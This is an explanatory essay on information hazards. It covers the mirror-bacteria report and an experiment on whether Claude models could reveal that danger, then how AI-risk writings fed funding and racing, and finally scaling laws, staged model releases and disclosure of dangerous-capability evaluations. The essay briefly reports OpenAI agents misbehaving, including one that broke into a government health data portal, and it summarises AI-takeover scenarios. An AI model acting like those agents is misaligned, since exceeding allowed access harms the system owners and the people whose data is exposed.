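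Few of these responses are binding. The main exception is the American policy of July 2026, which bans federal funding for mirror organisms if they could seriously harm society. It doesn't cover private money or other countries. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland early in 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not agreed even to a ban on research aimed directly at creating mirror life.

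### Did the report stop anyone?

*Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism as of July 2026. Contributors to Think Global Health say that, to the best of their knowledge, all such research has halted. If so, a field with public funding in the United States, China and Europe gave up its most ambitious goal within about five years.

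However, nobody inspects laboratories to confirm this. Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's College London, told Zadeh that a batch of papers appeared soon after American officials lifted their pause on funding risky virus experiments in 2017. This suggested to her that work had continued during the pause.

The timing also makes it hard to credit publication with stopping the research. Adamala and Glass changed their minds during the private discussions, before the report existed. Two researchers who had been excited about mirror life likewise wrote in The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they changed their minds when they learned how deadly the bacteria might be. The researchers whose decisions are best documented stopped because of the investigation and the conversations it started. Some of the other projects might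 have ended anyway, since grants run out and nobody was close to succeeding.

Private briefings might have been enough to stop the work under way in 2024, because there were only a few projects and a few agencies funding them, and the group had already briefed some of those agencies. Staying quiet would have been much less effective over the following 10 to 30 years, as new students, companies and funders came across the same exciting idea without knowing why earlier researchers had dropped it. The American government also probably could not have banned funding for mirror organisms without naming them in public. Publication probably had the most effect on projects that nobody had proposed yet, which leave no records.

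### Did it interest the wrong people?

There is no public sign that anyone has started working on mirror bacteria because of the report, but this is weak evidence that publishing it was safe. Only two years have passed, a serious attempt would take much longer, and someone who meant harm would keep the work secret. Al-Qaeda's interest in biological weapons became public only because a journalist happened to buy a computer that contained the group's files.

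The muted public reaction may have helped here, since the people who paid most attention were biologists, funders and officials. But the attention hazard didn't end with the original report. Each new brief, conference and magazine article makes the danger easier to notice, and the RAND guide explains how people might create mirror life. Officials who write rules need some of this information, but most other readers need only the conclusion.

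The report attracted people and money to defensive research. Open Philanthropy, the Sloan, Packard and Moore foundations and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison supported a new organisation, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to coordinate research on the risk. Defensive research could speed up the development of mirror bacteria if it required making the same components. The Science article therefore says that nobody should make mirror bacteria or their key components for such research.

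### The critics

Some scientists think the danger is too remote or too speculative to deserve this much attention. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, pointed out in Cara (2026), *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, that a mirror bacterium would need a whole parallel set of working parts, and said that "we are nowhere near that level of integration". Another of Cara's experts took the threat "not at all" seriously because nobody had come close to making mirror life. These objections are a good reason not to panic, but they don't conflict much with the report, which also estimates that the technology is at least a decade away and calls for rules to be in place before it arrives.

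Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, objects more directly. He thinks a mirror organism would do badly because it would face fierce competition and could not use the same food as other organisms. He told Ornes that, among possible harms to the human race, "this is about position 382 on my list". The Science paper addresses the food problem and still treats growth outside the laboratory as plausible. Other critics note that glycans, carbohydrates found on many germs, come in both left- and right-handed forms and that immune systems recognise both.

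Researchers can test part of this safely. Fady wants them to check whether immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which doesn't require a mirror bacterium. His centre's computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against one, but he regards the evidence on immunity as less certain. These experiments can't show how a complete organism would behave in a forest or an ocean, because the only full test is to release one. Ellington's disagreement with the report may therefore never be resolved, and the case for restraint has to rest on how bad the worst outcome would be.

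A second group of critics is more concerned about losing useful research. Ting Zhu, who runs a molecular biology laboratory at Westlake University in China, has spent about ten years trying to build a mirror-image ribosome, the cell structure that assembles proteins, according to Zadeh. It could make mirror molecules for medicine more efficiently than chemists can. Zhu says that "it is crucial to distinguish mirror-image molecular biology from mirror-image life", and that a living mirror organism is far beyond present-day science. Adamala would stop short of building the ribosome, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Glass agrees that a mirror ribosome would shorten the timetable. So the claim that nobody is pursuing mirror life is true only of projects with that stated aim. Work that some of the report's authors consider a major step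 towards mirror life continued after the report came out, for reasons unrelated to making an organism.

Participants in a 2025 workshop poll were divided on prohibition, with 31% opposed and 27% in favor, according to the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). But 80% thought governments should already be considering regulation. James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, says that on present evidence nobody really thinks people should make mirror life, so most of the remaining argument is about which earlier steps to allow.

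Alexander Titus, a computational biologist who sits on a US national commission on biotechnology, objects to the publicity. He told Zadeh that a doomsday scenario distracts from "real, measurable" biological threats, and that the field risks becoming "the boy who cried wolf". If mirror life still doesn't exist in 2050, officials may take the next warning less seriously, even if the first warning is what prevented it. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* argues instead that the possible harm is large enough to justify an early warning despite the uncertainty. The 2024 report reduced the risk of crying wolf by saying that the threat was not imminent, though news coverage about the end of all life tends to obscure such qualifications.

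### Could an AI model have revealed the danger?

Keeping the report secret would have protected people only while others were unlikely to work out the danger themselves. Esvelt (2025), *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, describes an experiment in the last weeks before the report's publication that tested whether AI models could already help them do so. Esvelt recruited 12 people with graduate training in biology who did not know about the report. He gave them an hour to work out what would happen if someone released a mirror version of *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. Ten of them, chosen at random, could use Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as web search, while the other two had only web search.

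Esvelt, who had helped write the report, then questioned Sonnet himself while trying not to reveal anything he knew. He did the same with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and less capable model. After 15 minutes with each model, he submitted its summary of the conversation. Sonnet graded all the answers against the technical report's conclusions. It also graded the 2010 Wired article as a measure of what was already public.

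| Who asked | Source of help | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 biologists unaware of the report | Sonnet and web search | 28.5 on average |
| 2 biologists unaware of the report | Web search only | 43.5 on average |
| Nobody | The 2010 Wired article | 36 |
| Esvelt | Sonnet | 80.2 |
| Esvelt | Haiku | 5 |

Sonnet did not help the ten biologists find the danger. It often answered that the bacteria could not grow, and the biologists mostly believed it. Esvelt kept prompting it to explain and reconsider, and it eventually derived most of the report's conclusions. Haiku kept answering that mirror bacteria could not survive anywhere.

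Esvelt uses these results to propose four stages. At the first, a model can't work out a danger even when an expert who already knows about it asks the questions. At the second, it can work out the danger when that expert asks, at the third when an expert who doesn't know about the danger asks, and at the fourth when anyone asks. He places Haiku at the first stage and Sonnet at the second. The two models differ in size and came out at about the same time, so the study does not show how quickly models move from one stage to the next. Esvelt thinks a new model might skip a stage.

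The study is small, and the web-only average comes from two people. Esvelt acknowledges that he may have given Sonnet hints unintentionally. Sonnet may also have favoured its own summary when it graded the answers. But the gap between 28.5 and 80.2 is large enough that the questioner's knowledge probably mattered a great deal.

At the end of 2024, withholding the report would still have offered some protection, since a biologist who spent an hour with a leading AI model would probably have come away reassured. But AI models were improving so quickly that this protection was unlikely to last the 10 to 30 years it might take to build a mirror bacterium. This supports the decision to publish. Silence would have used up time that scientists and governments needed to agree on rules, in order to protect information that people might soon have been able to get from AI models.

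Nobody can now repeat the test properly with a newer model, because its training data may include the report, so it could reproduce the answer from there. Esvelt suggests asking biologists who know of other dangers that are still secret to test new models under secure conditions, so that developers can add safeguards before the models reveal those dangers to everyone.

The results are less encouraging for a compromise like the one the biosecurity board first proposed for the H5N1 papers, which was to announce the danger and withhold the details. If a model is much more helpful when the user already knows what to look for, even a vague warning could help a reader recover some of the withheld details. But Esvelt knew the whole argument when he questioned Sonnet, and nobody has measured how much a person could recover after reading only the warning.

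## Writings about superintelligent AI as recruiting and funding documents

The mirror bacteria scientists warned a small group of researchers, most of whom were willing to stop. By contrast, some of the keenest readers of warnings about superintelligent AI founded companies to build it. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people in every area. Books, essays and scenarios published since about 2000 have presented both as feasible and perhaps near. Most of the writers meant to warn, but some now suspect that they helped speed up the technology's development.

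The early texts gave reasons to think superintelligent AI was possible, but almost nothing an engineer could use to build it. If they sped up development, they did so through recruiting, funding or rivalry.

### Yudkowsky, Thiel and DeepMind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. He originally wanted to build superhuman AI himself. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with MIRI's president Nate Soares, he realised in 2001 that such a machine might not be friendly, and in 2003 that this problem would be hard to solve.

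In 2010, the researchers Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg came to the institute's annual conference while looking for money for DeepMind, a new company that would try to build AGI. According to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, a technology investor who was already paying for much of the institute's work. Thiel's firm invested roughly $2 million. Yudkowsky and Soares confirm the introduction and count it among the effects of MIRI's work that they regard "with ambivalence or regret". Their confirmation is good evidence because they had a strong reason to leave the introduction out.

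Yudkowsky's intellectual influence on Legg is harder to establish. The two moved in the same small online circles in the early 2000s, but Legg has said that what persuaded him was Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, a cheerful book that extrapolated the growth of computing power. A feasibility forecast does seem to have recruited Legg, though perhaps Kurzweil's more than Yudkowsky's.

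*Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, reports that Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped because DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream for him. The introduction to Thiel was therefore valuable at the time, since few other investors would have funded the idea, but others became willing within about two years. It saved DeepMind about two years if Hassabis and Legg would otherwise have waited for those investors, and more if they would have given up.

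In late 2012, Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid against each other for the tiny company of three Toronto researchers whose neural network had just won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Google won with an offer of $44 million. The three large companies could see the value of image recognition without a theory of superintelligence.

### Bostrom's book and the founding of OpenAI

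Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, argued that a machine much smarter than people could gain control of the future, and that its goals might not include human welfare. A few weeks later Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up funder Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

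In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI". That December, the two announced OpenAI, with $1 billion in pledges.

These emails, which came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, are the best evidence in this history that a warning contributed to a decision to build. They were written at the time by people who didn't expect the public to read them. They record a rivalry effect, with Google as the rival. Google had bought DeepMind in January 2014, so Yudkowsky's introduction in 2010 also contributed, indirectly, to the alarm of 2015. But the step from "this is dangerous" to "we should build it" depended on Altman's belief that nobody could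 stop AI from being built, and a reader of Bostrom did not have to share that belief. Bostrom had warned that a race between developers would make them skimp on safety.

The book was also just one of several influences. Musk told CNBC in June 2014, a month before the book was published, that he had invested in DeepMind to keep an eye on AI. He later said that another reason he founded OpenAI was an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page over whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Altman had studied AI at Stanford. The scientists OpenAI hired, including Ilya Sutskever of the Toronto trio, could see for themselves how fast neural networks were improving.

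In February 2023 Altman gave Yudkowsky much more credit. He wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, had "got many of us interested in AGI" and "was critical in the decision to start OpenAI". This post is weaker evidence than the emails, although people often quote it as a confession by the industry, because Altman wrote it more than seven years after the founding and about two months after ChatGPT came out, and was needling a prominent critic who thought companies like OpenAI should not exist. The post also credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded, which is well supported. The claim about OpenAI is plausible, since Bostrom drew on Yudkowsky's ideas, but the documents from 2015 are better evidence of Bostrom's influence than of Yudkowsky's.

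Some AI researchers at the time expected warnings to reduce funding rather than attract it. In *The Scouts*, a podcast episode about this period, one speaker recalls that people in the field felt threatened by Yudkowsky and Bostrom and worried that the complaints would be "bad for funding". This worry was wrong for the field as a whole.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Unlike Yudkowsky and Bostrom, Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted people to hurry. In June 2024, soon after losing his job on an OpenAI safety team, he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page online essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and urged the United States to beat China to it (Aschenbrenner, 2024).

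The forecast is a sum. Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. He estimates that hardware and spending add about half an order of magnitude a year and that better algorithms add another half. Four years after GPT-4, that makes

4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 4 orders of magnitude,

or 10,000 times as much. On top of this come what he calls "unhobbling" gains, such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can work alone. He argued that a jump of roughly this size had taken AI from the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so another one should reach AGI.

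The second step is more speculative. Once AI can do AI research, companies could run hundreds of millions of copies of it, which might compress a decade of algorithmic progress (five more orders of magnitude) into a year or less. The obvious weakness is that researchers also need computers for their experiments, and running more copies wouldn't provide them.

In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", Congress to spend trillions, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He says his main claim is descriptive, and that the project is inevitable whether or not it is good. But he also calls it the only sane option. If enough officials believe a forecast like this, their belief can help make it come true, as belief in Moore's forecast did.

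Aschenbrenner compares his circle to Leo Szilard and the other early atomic physicists, but Szilard tried to keep results out of print. In a public essay, Aschenbrenner complained that American laboratories were handing their secrets to China and argued that superintelligence would decide the military balance. He revealed few technical details, since he relied on public information, his own ideas and San Francisco gossip. But Chinese officials could read his case for urgency as easily as American officials could, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether it changed anything there.

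*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a scorecard on a personal website, finds that most of the predictions it checks about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course by May 2026, but the political predictions did much worse. One correct technical prediction was that models would improve by spending longer on each answer, which OpenAI demonstrated with a new model a few months after the essay was published.

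### The fund

Aschenbrenner started an investment fund, also called Situational Awareness, at about the time he published the essay, and the essay helped the fund attract money. Goldman (2025), in a Fortune profile of Aschenbrenner, describes founders and investors passing the essay around. The profile also quotes Graham Duncan, an experienced hedge fund investor who put his own money into the fund after finding the essay "provocative".

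The first backers, however, already knew Aschenbrenner. The investor Nat Friedman reportedly got in touch after reading one of Aschenbrenner's blog posts in 2023, and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had met him at a dinner in 2021.

The fund's growth and collapse were extraordinary. *Situational Awareness LP* (2026) compiles the public filings up to March 2026, and press reports cover the rest.

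| Date | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | $255 million | Disclosed US-listed holdings |
| End of 2025 | $5.5 billion | Disclosed US-listed holdings |
| March 2026 | $9.3 billion | Assets reported to the regulator |
| Peak, before the July 2026 crash | $45 billion, or "more than $20 billion" | Press reports, which disagree |
| End of July 2026 | About $10 billion | Press reports |
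| November 2026 | More than $10 billion | Press reports |

The fund had borrowed heavily, and it crashed when AI-related shares fell sharply and it could not meet its lenders' demands for more collateral. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Ken Griffin's firm Citadel bought most of the fund's public holdings at more than 10% below market value, and that the fund lost 67% in July. If that loss left $10 billion, the fund had about $30 billion at the start of July, which matches neither of the reported peaks. The Wall Street Journal and CNBC reported the higher peak, and the Financial Times reported the lower one.

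The US Securities and Exchange Commission then sent banks subpoenas about the fund's trading, according to Parmar, Doherty and White (2026) in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*. They add that such an inquiry does not necessarily mean that anyone is suspected of wrongdoing. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* estimated on 19 November 2026 that about $5 billion of the fund was a stake in the AI company Anthropic. Despite the fund's third-quarter loss, investors who had been in it since January were up 88.5% by the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*.

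The fund's investments sped up AI less than their size suggests. Someone who buys shares on the stock market usually pays another investor, not the company, though a higher share price lets the company raise money more cheaply later. Fortune (2026) describes the fund as betting mainly on electricity and computing capacity, with large holdings in a fuel-cell maker and a company that rents out AI computers. Those industries had richer backers. In January 2025, when the fund's disclosed holdings were worth about a quarter of a billion dollars, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. The fund's money was also easy to replace. When the fund had to sell nearly all its public shares within a few days in July, another investor bought most of them overnight. The Anthropic stake may be an exception, if the fund bought it from the company,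 but $5 billion is the stake's current value and is little guide to how much Anthropic received.

The fund also gave Aschenbrenner a financial interest in being believed. A spokesperson told Goldman that almost all his net worth was in the fund. Several safety researchers thought he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch, and one former colleague said they "basically think he sold out". His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that he was putting his money where his mouth was.

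### From the essay to Washington

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the first was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Aschenbrenner had predicted such a project five months earlier.

Aschenbrenner probably made the proposal easier for the commission to endorse, but no public document shows that he caused it. Goldman reports that policymakers and national security officials had been circulating his essay, and Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka had praised it online. The timing and the phrase don't prove much, because Altman had used the same comparison in his email to Musk nine years earlier. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how such a programme might work, seems about right in saying that people in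 Silicon Valley had discussed the prospect for years before Aschenbrenner's essay took it mainstream.

One of the commission's members told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the commission's report, at nearly 800 pages, contained almost no evidence for this. Frisch and Peierls also had no evidence of a German project when they recommended building a weapon, but unlike the commission, they said so.

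The recommendation distressed some people who had spent years warning about AI. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one commenter wrote that they had cried all day and added, "And we contributed". *Against Aschenbrenner*, an earlier forum post about the essay, had warned that treating AI as a matter of national security makes a dangerous race more likely and shuts out options such as a pause.

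The government's later actions only slightly resemble the prediction. In November 2025 President Trump signed an order creating the Genesis Mission, which puts the Department of Energy's laboratories to work on AI for science. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* notes that the order used explicit Manhattan Project language. Yet by May 2026 the leading AI labs had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the administration had loosened controls on chip exports to China, the opposite of what Aschenbrenner wanted. His deadline runs to 2028, so he may still be right.

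### AI 2027 and its reader in the White House

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, tells a similar story as a warning. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI because he no longer trusted it to behave responsibly. He and four co-authors, including the blogger Scott Alexander, describe month by month how a fictional American company automates programming and then AI research during 2027, while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. In one of the two endings, the Americans keep racing and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control, but a very small group ends up with enormous power.

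The authors said they aimed for predictive accuracy and hoped to start a broad conversation about where AI was heading and how to steer it. They chose a concrete story because abstract warnings are hard to picture and check. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's own median estimate for AGI was 2028, a year later than the title suggests, and some of his co-authors expected it even later.

In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of The New York Times that he had read "AI 2027". Douthat asked whether the United States could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up at the mercy of Chinese AI.

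Critics of publication could cite Vance, who still worried about losing the AI race after reading *AI 2027*, a story in which racing kills everyone, though he already held that view before he read it. At a summit in Paris that February, two months before the scenario appeared, he had said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. In July the administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race*. Nothing suggests that *AI 2027* made American policy either more aggressive or more cautious. It may have exposed Vance to the possibility of losing control of AI when he would otherwise have heard only about competition.

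### The companies' own timetables

AI companies now publish dates by which they expect to build advanced AI. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated, intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said the company might completely fail to meet these goals.

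Timetables from the leaders of AI companies are closer to the chip industry's roadmaps than anything Yudkowsky or Bostrom wrote. Their companies have money and staff, and their suppliers need to know how many data centres and power plants to plan for. Altman gave his dates alongside about $1.4 trillion in commitments to build computing capacity. A competitor reading such a timetable learns what a leading company thinks is achievable, which is more useful than a philosopher's opinion.

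It's hard to say whether the dates themselves speed anything up. OpenAI would presumably have worked towards automated research without announcing a target month. A company raising huge sums also has a reason to sound confident, so investors should discount the dates somewhat. A public timetable does help governments see roughly how long they have to prepare, and it lets outsiders check whether the company kept to it.

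### Would the money have come anyway?

People who defend the warnings say that ordinary commercial forces would have produced the same boom, and a lot of evidence supports them. The early money that can be traced to fear of AI was small. OpenAI had received only about $130 million in donations by 2019, a fraction of what its founders had announced. The Stargate plan is nearly 4,000 times as large as those donations. In the years between, computing got much cheaper and neural networks kept improving as they grew. Then ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in about two months, so even an investor who had never heard of Bostrom could see that people wanted the product.

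Fear of AI was one of the reasons people founded OpenAI, and OpenAI built ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success can't count as a cause wholly separate from the warnings about AI. How much those warnings sped up AI development depends on two unknowns: the chance *p* that nobody would have founded OpenAI, or anything like it, without them, and the number of years *g* that would then have passed before another company set off a similar boom. The expected acceleration is *p* × *g*.

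Google had a capable chatbot in 2021 and did not release it widely, which suggests that *g* was more than zero but perhaps not large. If *p* is 20% and *g* is one year, the warnings brought the boom forward by about ten weeks, and if *p* is 80% and *g* is four years, by more than three years. Both estimates are reasonable. The emails and investment records show who met whom and who paid for what, but not what Google would have done without OpenAI, and more records probably wouldn't settle that question.

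The calculation also leaves out what the warnings did for safety. In January 2015, a few months after recommending Bostrom's book, Musk gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. Some would have come to the subject after ChatGPT without reading any of these warnings, but the field they joined already had a decade of work behind it, and the earlier writers deserve much of the credit for that.

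Even this benefit is hard to separate from acceleration. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers, and that method is a large part of why ChatGPT was pleasant to use.

### The arguments of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, officials talked about superintelligence both as something to win and as something to control, sometimes in the same speech. Talk of winning should dominate by now if the warnings mostly fed a race, and talk of control if they mostly created concern.

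President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" in September, the Associated Press reported. Three weeks later he set up a task force named the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner. In November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. That condition is an example of the rivalry effect, but any president might say much the same about a technology with obvious military uses, whether or not anyone had written an essay about it.

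China offers better evidence that the warnings spread concern. Also in November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, ran an essay warning that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the term in 1965, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom did more than anyone to popularise it. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that month, China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in December. This is far from a treaty, but the leaders of rival powers were discussing a danger that most politicians had regarded as science fiction when *Superintelligence* came out.

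Officials also had more recent reasons to worry. In June an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government health data portal, and by October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Information Age and Fortune. Such incidents would have alarmed governments even if philosophers had never written about superintelligent AI. The earlier writings may have mattered most in how officials interpreted the incidents, since a minister who has heard of AI escaping human control is less likely to treat one as an ordinary software fault.

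## AI capability papers and staged releases

Bostrom and Aschenbrenner argued that very powerful AI was possible, but they gave engineers little they could use. Technical papers from AI companies describe measurements and training methods, and sometimes come with finished models. The most important readers of these papers already have computers, staff and money, as the readers of the chip roadmaps did.

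### Scaling laws

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns by predicting the next word or part of a word in a huge amount of text, and its "loss" measures how wrong the predictions are. The researchers trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a smooth curve, called a power law, as they added more of any of three ingredients. As long as the other two were plentiful,

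L = (X_c / X)^α

Here L is the loss, X is the amount of the ingredient, and X_c is a constant fitted to the data. The exponent α was about 0.076 for the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 0.095 for the amount of text, and 0.050 for computing power.

Ten times as much computing therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. A company whose model has a loss of 3.0 could expect a loss of about 2.67 with 10 times as much computing and 2.12 with 1,000 times as much. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much computing.

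Those returns were poor but predictable. A manager usually can't know whether a research project ten times the size will achieve anything. With a power law, researchers could train a few small models cheaply and extend the line to estimate the loss of an expensive one. In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters as its predecessor and whose loss was close to the line. For GPT-4, in 2023, the company predicted the final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The line did not show which abilities would appear at which loss, so whoever approved the budget still had to believe that lower loss would lead to something people wanted to buy.

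Other companies repeated the paper's main mistake, which suggests they followed its advice. Kaplan's team advised using most of any extra computing for bigger models and little for more text. Over the next two years, DeepMind built a model with 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia built one with 530 billion, both trained on about as much text as the much smaller GPT-3. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that model size and text should grow at about the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, used more than four times as much text and beat the 280-billion-parameter model with the same amount of computing. So the 2020 paper probably encouraged competitors to spend more and led them to spend some of the money badly.

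"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" probably had less effect on funding than its fame suggests. Baidu researchers had reported similar power laws in 2017, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI six months before the paper came out. GPT-3 was also more persuasive to funders than the paper's graphs. Even if OpenAI had not published the paper, the idea would have reached another company, because Kaplan, McCandlish and several of their co-authors soon left to start Anthropic.

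### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI had already tried a staged release with GPT-2, which it announced on 14 February 2019. The model could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, and OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. The company therefore described the model in a paper but at first released only a version with about a twelfth of the parameters. It then released larger versions in steps, while it and outside researchers looked for misuse.

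| Date in 2019 | Release |
|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI releases 124 million parameters |
| May | OpenAI releases 355 million |
| 20 August | OpenAI releases 774 million |
| 22 August | Two outsiders release their own copy of the full model, with 1.5 billion |
| 5 November | OpenAI releases the full model, with 1.5 billion |

The two outsiders, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had just finished master's degrees at Brown University and used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI had withheld its training text as well as the model, but it had described in its paper how it chose the text, so Gokaslan and Cohen could gather similar material. They argued that others could replicate the model too, and that researchers needed large models to learn to detect machine-written text. That August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

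The delay therefore kept the full model out of other people's hands for about six months, and for less time if anyone built a copy and kept it private. Some groups cooperated. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June 2019 that he would release his own version, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original. OpenAI's refusal to release its models helped create a community that wanted to reproduce them, and a year later Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3.

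In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had also learned that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than text from the 774-million-parameter version, and that its own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. It's hard to tell whether caution prevented misuse or GPT-2, which was not very good by later standards, posed little risk anyway. Secrecy would not have lasted in any case. By July 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had reproduced the full model in a day for $672.

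OpenAI still thought staged release was useful, but it did not use it for GPT-3. It kept that model on its own computers and sold access, which let it watch for misuse and cut off users. For GPT-4, it also withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge in 2023 that the company had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

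### What o1 revealed and what R1 explained

A release can reveal that something works, how it works, or both. For "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, one company revealed that the approach worked and another revealed how.

OpenAI announced o1, the first prominent reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It scored 74% on a difficult American school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI published a graph showing that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more computing power for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and with more time spent thinking. OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it hid o1's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

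Competitors therefore knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved. The Chinese company DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model 69 days after OpenAI's announcement. Alibaba followed the next week and Google in December. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after the announcement, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on the same exam. Anyone could download R1, and DeepSeek published a paper on how it had trained the model.

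The method was surprisingly simple. DeepSeek gave an existing language model problems whose answers a computer could check, rewarded it for correct answers, and repeated this many times. An early version's score on the exam rose from about 16% to 71% without training on any human-written examples of reasoning. The researchers also described two approaches that were more complicated and had failed for them, which would have saved other teams some time.

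Within days of the paper's release, a group at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a tiny model that solved number puzzles, for less than $30. That is a much smaller achievement than building R1, so the two speeds aren't directly comparable. Still, the two cases suggest that large companies with experienced researchers could get a long way once they knew the approach worked, while students and small companies needed the method.

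DeepSeek's work began before the o1 announcement. It published the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1 in February 2024, seven months before o1, and Reuters reported on OpenAI's reasoning project that July. The announcement probably led DeepSeek and others to put far more computing power behind an idea they already had. That may have saved months, but it could hardly have saved years when so many teams were close.

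In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese and still some months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, reported that month that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the group. Secrecy about methods has probably helped keep the gap open, but so have the leading American companies' larger computing budgets. A company can't take back weights it has released if someone later finds a dangerous use for them.

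### Tests for dangerous capabilities

AI companies also publish results of tests for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a biological weapon. Outsiders need such results to judge whether a model is safe to release. But Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, an early and influential case for this testing, warned that publication could also spread the abilities. They identified four things to be careful with:

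- **Results** can show that a new kind of attack is possible, and so attract money to weapons programmes.
- **Datasets** of test questions can double as training material for a dangerous model.
- **Elicitation techniques**, the prompts and extra training that bring out a model's hidden abilities, work equally well for an attacker.
- **Trained models** that researchers have deliberately made dangerous could leak. Shevlane and colleagues compare the most inventive work of this kind to gain-of-function research.

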